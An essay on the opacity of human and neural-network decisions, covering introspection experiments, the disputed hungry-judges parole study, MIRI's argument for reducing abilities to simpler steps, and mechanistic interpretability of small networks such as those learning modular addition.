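In his Slate Star Codex notes, Alexander wondered whether only machines are opaque. He asked whether the brain is transparent to itself, or whether we have to guess at the reasons behind our own thinking, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, much as an observer would, instead of by introspection.

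In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues reported an effect they called *choice blindness*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed each person the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the switch immediately only 13% of the time, and no more than 26% of the time even when counting those who later said they had suspected something. Some explained their choice by features of the face they had rejected, such as its earrings.

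These were quick choices with little at stake, and a judge who has read a file and must write a verdict may know more about why she decided as she did. But the experiments show that people can give fluent, sincere reasons that have little to do with the cause of their decision. Such explanations lack faithfulness, which is also a worry about explanations of networks.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue from evidence of this kind that critics hold machines to a double standard. Nobody asks a judge to describe the processes in her brain. The paper's example of the stricter standard for machines is a British parliamentary committee's view in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted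 that this might mean delaying the use of deep networks, and that regulators might have to require more transparent systems even if they were less accurate.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain a thing's behaviour: by its physical make-up, its design, or its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, we say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A complete record of her neurons would not help anyone who wanted to know her reasons. They conclude that explanations of algorithmic decisions should resemble the one about Mary's savings, and that accounts of a system's internal parts are usually too long and technical to justify an action.

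This is a fair point about the form an explanation should take. But it doesn't make networks easier to explain, because human and machine decisions can both be opaque. The double standard could also justify asking more of judges instead of less of machines. And Zerilli and colleagues accept that a useful explanation isn't necessarily a true one, so a short account in everyday terms would still need evidence that it is faithful.

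### The hungry judges

To support the comparison, McCluskey writes that under the current system, a prisoner who doesn't get parole ought to hear that there is "nearly a 50% chance" that the reason was how long ago the judge last ate.

The claim goes back to *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. About four-fifths of the cases were requests for parole, and the rest mostly concerned its terms. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. This pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and plans for rehabilitation. They suggested that deciding case after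 case tires judges, who then default to leaving the prisoner where he is.

McCluskey doesn't show how he reached his figure, but it can be derived from the study's numbers. Judges turned down 64.2% of requests overall. If every prisoner had had the same 65% chance of approval as those heard first, judges would have turned down 35%. Timing would then account for the other 29.2 points, or 45% of all refusals. However, almost half of these refusals were postponements. And when Danziger and colleagues compared the effects of the minutes since the break and the number of cases decided since then, only the number of cases was significant.

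The judges' own answers support the argument that human decisions are opaque. Danziger and colleagues showed 16 board members three descriptions of how the order of cases might relate to the rulings. Fifteen said there was no relation, and the other chose the opposite of the real pattern.

Critics doubted that the order of cases was random. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, called the finding too neat to be plausible and wanted to see it in another group of judges. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined further hearings and interviewed participants. They argued that prisoners heard shortly after a break were more likely to have a lawyer. If lawyers also improve prisoners' chances, the success rate would fall during each session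 even if judges never got tired.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the effect was smaller than it looked. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for refusals. A judge who wants to finish by a certain time can fit in one more short case but not a long one, so a disproportionate share of the last cases in a session will be refusals. The original data also give some reason for caution about the end of the session. Danziger and colleagues' graph covers 95% of the cases, and they note that the drop is about 45 points instead of 65 when only the first 80% of cases in each session are counted.

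Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 rulings from the same setting. They, too, found that prisoners who appeared later had a lawyer less often, but the order still mattered when they held the presence of a lawyer fixed. Their tests gave little support to the idea that judges were aiming for a certain session length. The effect was smaller, with an advantage of up to 20 percentage points for appearing early, although a footnote describes a fall from 60% to around 30%.

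Their figures allow a rough check on McCluskey's "nearly 50%". Each place further from the break lowered the chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points. The average case came 3.6 to 5.5 places after the first, depending on the judge, so its chance of parole was 5 to 8 points lower than the first case's. Judges refused 42% of the requests in this sample, so the order of cases would explain perhaps 12 to 18% of refusals.

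Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2011 study, and the data come from the same boards, so nobody has yet done what Rachlinski asked for. Evidence from other courts is mixed. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges who were less likely to grant the earlier requests. But *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* reports that asylum grants were 3.7 percentage points more likely after a football win than after a loss, though the difference essentially disappeared if the applicant had a lawyer present. In *Heat and law enforcement*, judges dismissed just under 5% fewer cases on days with a mean temperature above 90°F, and terms of confinement were about 6.5% longer.

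Together, these studies make it likely that irrelevant circumstances sway some judges without their knowing it, but they don't support the claim that a missed meal explains nearly half of refusals.

### Who can answer for the decision

A common reply to the double-standard argument is that a person can at least be asked. Brent Mittelstadt and others, quoted by Zerilli and colleagues, wrote in 2016 that human decision-makers can in principle state their rationale when asked. The experiments on stockings and faces show that the stated rationale may not be what caused the decision, but a judge's reasons have uses beyond describing her mind. If she writes that she refused parole because the prisoner had no rehabilitation plan, he can produce the plan. A higher court can rule that the law doesn't allow that ground, and a later prisoner can hold her to what she wrote. Her reasons are useful in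 these ways even if tiredness also affected her decision, although they won't reveal that it did.

A network can't bear responsibility in this way, but the officials who decide to use it can. The law could require them to publish the grounds of each refusal and to defend them on appeal. The grounds would have to be faithful to the network, or a prisoner could win his appeal and get the same score for the same hidden cause the next time. (Whether a language model can give a faithful account of itself is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

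A network is in one respect easier to test than a judge, because an investigator can submit the same file a thousand times, change one fact each time, and see how the score changes. A judge who decided the same case before and after lunch would remember the first decision. Researchers needed hundreds of rulings to detect an effect of timing, and they still can't tell whether it changed the outcome for any particular prisoner.

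A reader raised a different objection in the comments under McCluskey's essay. The reader argued that people have developed many fixes for human biases, often tied to the way humans think. A thinker that was as clear as a human overall, but clear about different things, would seem alien to us, and we would trust it much less. On this view, we aren't justified in trusting such a thinker as much as a human just because it is no more opaque.

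Everyone knows what it is like to be tired, so once researchers suspected that tiredness was affecting parole boards' rulings, they could propose an easy remedy. Meier and colleagues suggest compulsory breaks. A network may have an equally harmful fault that nobody would think to look for, because no human has ever made that mistake. Even so, familiarity isn't a reliable guide, since the board members knew about tiredness and still missed its likely effect on their own rulings. People could also learn a network's typical mistakes, but they would have to do so by experiment, because the formula for each decision doesn't show what those mistakes are.

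## The case for reducing learned behaviour to simpler steps

Someone who knew why a network's method works could predict some of its mistakes. Researchers around MIRI wanted this kind of understanding and doubted that training a network would provide it. They wanted to know how any system, human or machine, could have an ability such as planning or weighing evidence, whereas the prisoner wants to know why one network made one decision.

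They called the explanation they were looking for a *cognitive reduction*. It is an algorithm made of steps that are much simpler than the ability it explains, but that produce the ability when something carries them out. A cognitive reduction can also explain a confusion, if anyone who ran the algorithm would end up confused in the same way.

One of their examples was Dennett's treatment of free will. If physics determines everything a woman will do tonight, it seems she can't choose between going to the cinema and staying at home. But a program can list some actions, predict what would follow from each, and carry out the one with the best result. While it runs, it has to treat every listed action as possible because it hasn't yet worked out which one it will take. If it could report on its own state, it would report several open options, even though its code and data had already determined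 the outcome. A person who decides in roughly this way would feel free whether or not physics determines her choice. The algorithm explains this feeling without any step that is itself free, though it won't satisfy philosophers who think moral blame requires more.

### Planning without a planner

*Minimax*, a method for playing games such as chess, is a cognitive reduction of planning. It is an idealised version of what people do when they think "if I go there, she'll go there". Suppose a program has two possible moves, its opponent has two replies to each, and the game then ends. Each ending has a number that gives its value to the program.

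| Program's move | After the first reply | After the second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The opponent wants the program to do badly, so she will answer A with the reply that leaves 2, and B with the reply that leaves 4. The program therefore gives each move the smaller of its two numbers and picks the move with the larger result:

max(min(9, 2), min(6, 4)) = max(2, 4) = 4

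The program plays B and gives up the chance of 9. To choose B, it only listed some moves, looked up four numbers and made three comparisons. None of these steps is planning, though an onlooker might say that the program saw a trap and avoided it. In a longer game, the program repeats these steps at every level of the tree of moves and replies.

The three levels of explanation are almost the same here. The complete computation consists of three comparisons, the mechanism is the rule for making them, and the reason for playing B is that A allows a reply that leaves only 2. MIRI's researchers hoped to design AI systems that would likewise act for the same reasons as an idealised human. Without an account of an AI's reasons, they thought, people should be suspicious of any claim that it was pursuing the goals its designers intended.

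A real chess program can't follow every line of play to the end. It stops after a certain number of moves and estimates how good the position is. If a trained network supplies the estimates, minimax explains how the program combines them, but nobody has reduced the judgement behind them to simpler steps. (A later section covers evidence that a chess network looks ahead internally.)

MIRI compared AI research to the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess necessarily follows from any other. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe's argument was wrong. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how to program a computer to play perfect chess by comparing the consequences of moves. Deep Blue, which beat the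 human world champion, came 46 years later. MIRI argued that someone with only Poe's understanding wasn't ready to write a practical chess program, and that AI researchers may lack equally basic ideas about intelligence.

Philosophers had already worked out why this sort of explanation isn't circular. If a clever agent inside the head explains a person's cleverness, that agent would seem to need another one inside it, and so on. Dennett argued in the 1970s that this regress is harmless if the inner agents get steadily stupider, until the last ones do jobs that a simple machine could do. In 1975 Robert Cummins described the general method as *functional analysis*, which explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities that together produce it when organised in the right way. For example, an assembly line can build a car even if none of its workers could build one alone.

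David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that an information-processing machine needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine is meant to compute and why its strategy is suitable. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents information, and the implementation level covers its physical parts. Minimax is the same algorithm whether a chip or a person with a pencil carries it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks. They place the complete computation at the implementation level and a mechanism at the algorithmic level.

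### Putting the confusion in a box

A contributor to MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum warned that people who don't do cognitive reductions will "put [their] confusion in boxes and hide the actual problem". McCluskey quotes the passage, which gives the example of training neural networks to predict mathematics. The passage is about *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about claims that logic settles but nobody has yet proved or refuted.

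Someone who hasn't calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π would sensibly give a probability of one in ten that it is a 7. But the digit follows from the definition of π, and standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows, so she can only assign a probability of 0 or 1. The theory also can't explain why mathematicians grow more confident in an unproved conjecture as they check more cases.

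Suppose engineers train a network on statements that mathematicians have proved or refuted, and it learns to give probabilities for new ones. About 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. This would be useful, but nobody would have learned what counts as evidence for a mathematical claim or how much it should count, and the confusion about this would now be inside the black box of "what this neural net learns to do".

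The charge was right in one respect, since networks gained the ability to do advanced mathematics without the theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list advanced mathematics, along with Go and protein folding, among the things that networks can do and that no human knows how to program. Theorists have still made some progress on their own. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed treating probabilities for mathematical claims as market prices, and requiring that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, though theirs is far too slow to use.

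McCluskey includes the charge in a list of possible confusions about machine learning. In a footnote he allows that people at MIRI probably have a separate claim that is coherent but "not very compelling". He doesn't say why, but another item on his list suggests a reason. He is fairly confident that concepts are no longer a major obstacle to human-level AI, although some people had argued that deep learning must be far from it because philosophers have made so little progress on how concepts work. A network can learn to recognise chairs even though nobody can define "chair".

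The charge was about what people understand once the machine has an ability. That is a good reply to a different claim, that machines can't gain an ability until people understand it. Being able to inspect the network's formula doesn't help either, because the formula wouldn't show why 80% was a reasonable answer.

### Understanding before building

MIRI's main reason for wanting theory first was safety. It cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an automatic search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead of the capacitors that human designers rely on, one solution used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit would have failed without that computer nearby, and tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves. MIRI argues that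 testing is essential but isn't enough for systems more intelligent than people.

MIRI chooses research problems by asking what people would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler. Its example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, programmers know in principle how to find models that predict what the computer will observe. But a model might predict perfectly without anyone knowing which part of it represents carbon atoms, and then the computer couldn't tell which plan leads to more diamond. People who study trained networks face the same obstacle, because the information may be present without anyone knowing where it is or in what form.

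In February 2017 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Effability principle*, proposed that the more insight people have into the deep structure of an AI's thinking, the more likely they are to succeed in *aligning* it, which means making it pursue the intended goals. He announced the page in the comments under McCluskey's essay. His example is *expected utility*, which separates what an agent wants from what it believes:

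expected utility of an action = sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability × value

Yudkowsky imagines an agent that tries to grab some cheese and finds it too high to reach. Suppose the agent values the cheese at 10, and subtracts 1 for jumping and 3 for climbing on a box. At first it estimates that a jump has an 80% chance of reaching the cheese and a climb 90%. Jumping then scores 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and climbing scores 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, so it jumps. After it fails, it lowers its estimate for jumping to 10%. Jumping now scores 0, so it climbs. Its behaviour has changed, but it still values the cheese at 10.

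People who lack this distinction may think that an AI with fixed goals would be too rigid to cope with a changing world. Yudkowsky says he has met this argument many times. He thinks alignment might fail if other ideas of similar importance remain undiscovered. He also worries that these ideas may have to be discovered one after another, so researchers should start early.

Yudkowsky supports the example with theorems showing that any strategy that isn't plainly self-defeating matches some consistent set of probabilities and values. He concludes that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably end up with something like a set of values even if nobody designs them in, so its designers should write them in deliberately. But the theorems are about behaviour, so an agent might act as if it had separate beliefs and goals while its weights mixed the two together. An investigator looking for a part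 that held its goals would then not find one. Yudkowsky partly allows for this when he writes that the AI may only behave as if it had them as far as outsiders can tell.

The main rival to his proposal is the *supervisability principle*. Its supporters point out that human behaviour is the only thing already known to be aligned, so designers should focus on making the AI's behaviour match it as closely as possible. Both sides want to understand the system but disagree about which part of it matters most. A parole network could pass this kind of supervision by reproducing the decisions of experienced judges, including any effects of the judges' tiredness.

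A more basic objection is that there may be no neat theory to find. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagreed with MIRI about what to work on, suspected that the details of good reasoning are as messy as biology. Biology has some large principles, such as evolution, but simple rules capture little of the rest. AI researchers have often tried to write down an idealised version of how people do something, but this has not always produced the most capable system. The success of deep learning suggests that machines usually get good rules of reasoning by learning them.

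MIRI's researchers could answer that many things look messy until someone finds the principle behind them. Both sides may be right about different parts of the problem. Evolution explains why animals have eyes, but learning how the retina works still requires studying retinas. Similarly, a theory of probability might explain why a good reasoner changes her mind when she sees new evidence, but not include the thousands of facts she uses to interpret it. Lillicrap and Kording's examples of Go and balloons suggest that there is a great deal of this detailed knowledge.

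### Reduction after training

Nobody knew in advance how Bird and Layzell's circuit worked, but people found out by examining it. Mechanistic interpretability applies the same approach to trained networks. Researchers train a network first and then look for the algorithm it follows, rather than starting with an algorithm and building a machine to carry it out.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to how biologists study organisms. Investigators break a behaviour into simpler functions, work out which part of the system carries out each one, and then try to put the system back together. The first step is Cummins's functional analysis, but here the investigators have to discover how the system divides up.

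Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Olah's team studied a *circuit* (a set of connected parts that together carry out one task) that detects curves and has about 50,000 weights across five early layers. The team generated images that made each unit respond as strongly as possible, and used them to sort the units into families. They then traced the connections of the curve-detecting units back towards the input. Units that respond to simple patterns of light and dark feed units that detect short lines. These feed units that detect longer lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors.

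The units might have been responding only to particular curved objects common in the training photographs. To check, the team showed them artificial curves, and the units responded regardless of colour or whether the shape was filled in. One of the researchers then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, following the team's account, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

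This is strong evidence, because a badly mistaken account would be unlikely to have produced a working copy. It also meets, for one small part of a network, Lillicrap and Kording's demand that a useful description let people write a network by hand. But people already had the concept of a curve, and explaining how the network finds curves doesn't explain why it labels a particular photograph "dog".

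A theory of logical uncertainty, developed before building a system, would specify how confident people *ought* to be in a conjecture, whereas taking apart the mathematical network afterwards would show how it arrives at 80%. The network might turn out to use a crude rule that happens to work on familiar problems. Someone would still have to show that the method was a good one, but they would have a definite method to assess rather than just the network's output.

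In ordinary training, networks tend to represent more features than they have units, so a single unit may help to represent several unrelated things. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues for constraining a network's layout so that investigators can more easily match functions to parts. This approach doesn't require a theory of the learned ability in advance, but designers must give up some freedom over how they build the network.

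### What interpretability researchers have to assume

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements for its explanations. An explanation must be about the trained network itself, not any software around it. It must refer to things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. It must give an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and it must be falsifiable by a test.

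The first requirement leaves a lot out. A product built on a language model may also search the web, run programs and call the model many times, so explaining the model alone may not explain what the whole product does.

The third requirement makes faithfulness stricter than a match between outputs. Suppose one program runs minimax to choose its moves and another looks them up in a table precomputed with minimax. The two always play the same move, so the explanation "It compares the opponent's replies" predicts both perfectly, but it describes only the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* when its intermediate steps also match those of the network.

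To test for such a match, investigators need to know what the activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding. In a game-playing network that was suspected of using minimax, they would work like this:

- The activations carry the information. Investigators could train a *probe*, a simple model that reads information out of activations, to recover the value of the opponent's best reply.
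- The network uses the information. If investigators removed it by an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations, the network would play worse.
- The activations can be wrong. If investigators copied in the value from a different position, the network would choose a move that suited that value.

A probe alone could find information that the network never uses, so the other two tests matter for any claim about why the network made a move.

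These tests can't succeed if a network works in ways that no human could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for those that matter to a network's behaviour but that people could never understand, even with effort and a good explanation. They think interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, an assumption they call the *principle of explanatory optimism*. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, along with notes, tools and other aids.

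Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture contradicts Fazi's claim that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable, but they offer no arguments that it is true. It isn't yet precise enough to test, because it applies to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class" that nobody has defined.

Kästner and Crook offer some support for reducing learned behaviour to simpler steps. They see little reason to think that trained networks contain structure too alien for people to understand, since researchers can coin new concepts where they need them. Researchers also don't have to study billions of weights one at a time, because the same patterns recur many times in a network. Neuroscientists still can't explain the brain after decades of work, but Kästner and Crook argue that networks are much easier to study because nothing in them is hidden, a point Simon and colleagues also stress.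 This is a good reason to expect progress, but weaker evidence that people will understand most of a network, because biologists' successes don't show how much of biology they will be unable to explain.

Other philosophers question whether a network has one correct description to find. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often assume it does without saying so. Their example is the *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's activations into features, each of which is supposed to stand for something identifiable. Depending on its settings, it may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, which researchers often see as a problem to fix. Williams and colleagues instead think that the best way to divide up a network depends on what the investigator wants to do, just as a biologist can study an animal,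 an organ or a cell without deciding which of them is the real mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree. They hold that each network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, but accept that the best explanation for a human depends on how much precision that person needs. Someone who wants to guarantee that a network is safe needs more detail than someone who only wants to steer it. Under either position, two accounts at different levels can both be correct, but each must correctly predict what happens when someone changes the parts it mentions.

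Williams and colleagues also distinguish between the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a pattern of activations, and its *content*, such as curves or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use the word "feature" for both. An investigator might find a pattern that raises the score in a parole network, confirm this by intervention, and still be wrong about whether the pattern stands for "many convictions" or "comes from a certain district".

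### A case where the theory came first

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started with theory, as MIRI recommended, but applied it to trained networks instead of using it to design one. They used a mathematical theory of what any ideal predictor must keep track of to work out a shape that should appear in the activations, then trained networks and looked for it.

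One of their simple examples is a process that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who comes in partway through doesn't know which of the three is next, so she gives each a probability of 1/3. These probabilities make up her *belief state*, and she updates them by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a state = (chance of producing the observed digit and moving to that state) ÷ (total chance of that digit)

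Suppose she sees a 1. The probability of seeing the fixed 1 was 1/3, and the probability of seeing a 1 as the random digit was 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, for a total of 1/2. Dividing each by this total, she gives a probability of 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If she then sees another 1, it must have been the random digit, so she is certain that a 0 comes next.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, which also has three hidden states, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most large language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from this process, without showing it the hidden states. They then used linear regression,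 which fits a weighted sum, to map the network's 64 final activations onto the triangle, and the resulting points formed the same fractal.

A regression that combines 64 numbers might produce a shape that isn't there. To check for this, Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the data, and it also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The shape also emerged gradually during training.

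A second experiment tested whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. In the process above, 0 and 1 are equally likely both at the start and after the observer sees 1 and then 0. But in the second case she knows that the random digit isn't next, which affects her predictions of later symbols. Shai and colleagues used a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the ideal belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. The information wasn't in any single layer, so the researchers had to combine all the layers to recover it.

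The theory predicts part of this result, since a good predictor has to keep the information somewhere, but it doesn't require the linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form is a finding about what training produces.

By Harding's criteria, the experiments showed that the activations carry the information. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how the network updates its belief state. The processes were also small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model may use more than 50,000 tokens. For ordinary text, the ideal belief state would need more dimensions than the network has. A language model would therefore have to store a compressed version, and nobody knew what information that version would keep.

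Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how the updating works. Bayes' rule proceeds one symbol at a time, with each new belief depending on the last. A transformer's attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier symbols, handles them in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore predicted that attention would start from the belief held before any symbols were seen and add a separate correction for each symbol.

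Adding separate corrections gives a different answer from Bayes' rule. For the two 1s above, it gives only a 2/3 chance that the fixed 0 comes next, although the 0 is certain. A later part of the network has to correct this error. In small transformers trained on Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found two fractals. The one straight after attention had the shape their formula predicted, and the one at the end of the network matched the ideal beliefs. The weight given to earlier symbols also fell with distance at about the predicted rate. With one setting of the process, a symbol's weight fell by 45% with each further step back.

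These results go beyond a probe, because they describe the network's steps and explain why it departs from the ideal method partway through. But they come from very small networks and artificial data. The researchers also had the advantage that Bayes' rule had already reduced learning from evidence to multiplication and division. With the mathematical network, they would have no equally well-established rule to look for, and would have to work out the method from the weights and activations, as others have done for simple arithmetic.

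## How completely small networks have been explained

If trained networks follow methods that people can understand, researchers should be able to explain the smallest networks completely. They have tested this by training tiny networks on tasks with a known right answer, mostly in arithmetic. These tasks can be stated in one sentence, so if researchers fail to explain a network, the complexity of the world can't be the reason. The tests therefore also help to decide between Lillicrap and Kording's argument and Wolfram's.

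### A network that adds

The best-known success is a network that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again at 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with 512 hidden units on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

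The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Memorising the training pairs could not have produced it, so the network must have learned a general method.

The method is to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, which puts 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.5 and −0.866 for 8, and −1 and 0 for 6. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

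- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5
- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866

These values belong to 60°, the position of 2, and 8 + 6 is indeed 2 on a clock. To read off the answer, the network gives each candidate c a score:

score of c = cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c

This equals the cosine of the angle between the true sum and the candidate. Here the true sum, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

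With all 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next best 0.998. The network widens this margin by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In the main network studied, adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places around, depending on the circle. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first of these circles but −0.990 on the second. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five, so it has the highest total.

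Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this account in the weights. The numbers that represent the inputs consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used only five of them. The weights leading to the output matched the ten cosines and sines that the method uses, with an error of under 0.55%. A formula with five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs.

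They also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network do much worse, while removing everything except the five frequencies cut its *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70%. When they edited the hidden units' activations to remove the ten directions that carry the waves, the network did worse than random guessing.

The paper claims to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. This is fair for the algorithm but less so for the whole network. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 are each well described by a single frequency, but the other 79 are not, and the five waves leave 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Removing some of this remainder improves the network's performance, so the remainder probably does little for the task, but a complete account of the network would have to include it.

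The result is a real cognitive reduction by MIRI's standard, because none of the steps is itself modular addition and the identities show both how and why the steps give the right sum. Nobody designed the method into the network, so in this case it worked to train the network first and reduce its behaviour to simpler steps afterwards.

The account also explained the sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how much partly trained versions of the network relied on the five frequencies. The general method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, before accuracy on the unseen pairs rose. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers, helped by *weight decay*, a setting that penalises large weights. This makes one training run easier to understand, but only in hindsight, because the researchers could not predict when a jump would come.

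### Two methods for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that similar networks can add in different ways. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the *clock*. It uses attention to multiply one input's values by the other's. When they fixed the attention so that it couldn't do this, the network learned a different method, which they call the *pizza*.

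The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on this clock, and both midpoints lie on the line through the centre that joins 1 and 7. Every sum has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the circle. The network only needs to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and hidden units that turn negative totals into zero can easily compute absolute values.

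The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close still cause errors. Using several circles reduces these errors, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only its main circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

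The weakness also provides a test. In the pizza method, the score shrinks as the two inputs get further apart:

pizza score = clock score × |cos(half the angle between the inputs)|

For 8 and 6, which are 60° apart, the right answer scores 0.866 instead of 1. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. An investigator who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75% and attributed the rest to noise.

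As the researchers varied the width of the networks and the strength of attention, the networks switched sharply between the two methods. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel. Others used more complicated methods in which the numbers didn't form a circle. So an explanation of one network may not fit another with the same task and a slightly different design. Likewise, if a state replaced its parole network with a new version every year, an explanation of one version might not fit the next.

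### Rival accounts of reordering

The numbers in modular addition form a *group*, a collection in which any two members combine to give another member, and each member has a partner that undoes it. The 120 ways to reorder five cards also form a group. To combine two reorderings, you do one and then the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks learn all such operations in essentially the same way. Each reordering corresponds to a grid of numbers called a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. The clock method is a special case, because a rotation around a circle can be represented by a simple matrix of this kind.

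*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) described networks trained to combine two reorderings of five or six objects into one. Almost every hidden unit produced only a few distinct values, and each value marked a class of reorderings known as a *coset*. For example, the 120 reorderings of five cards fall into five classes of 24, according to which card ends up on top. A unit that responded only to these classes could not distinguish between orders of the other four cards, but enough units with different classes could together identify the reordering.

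The two accounts may be compatible, since a matrix can also encode which card ends up on top. But they differ about what individual units compute, even though both sets of researchers could inspect every weight.

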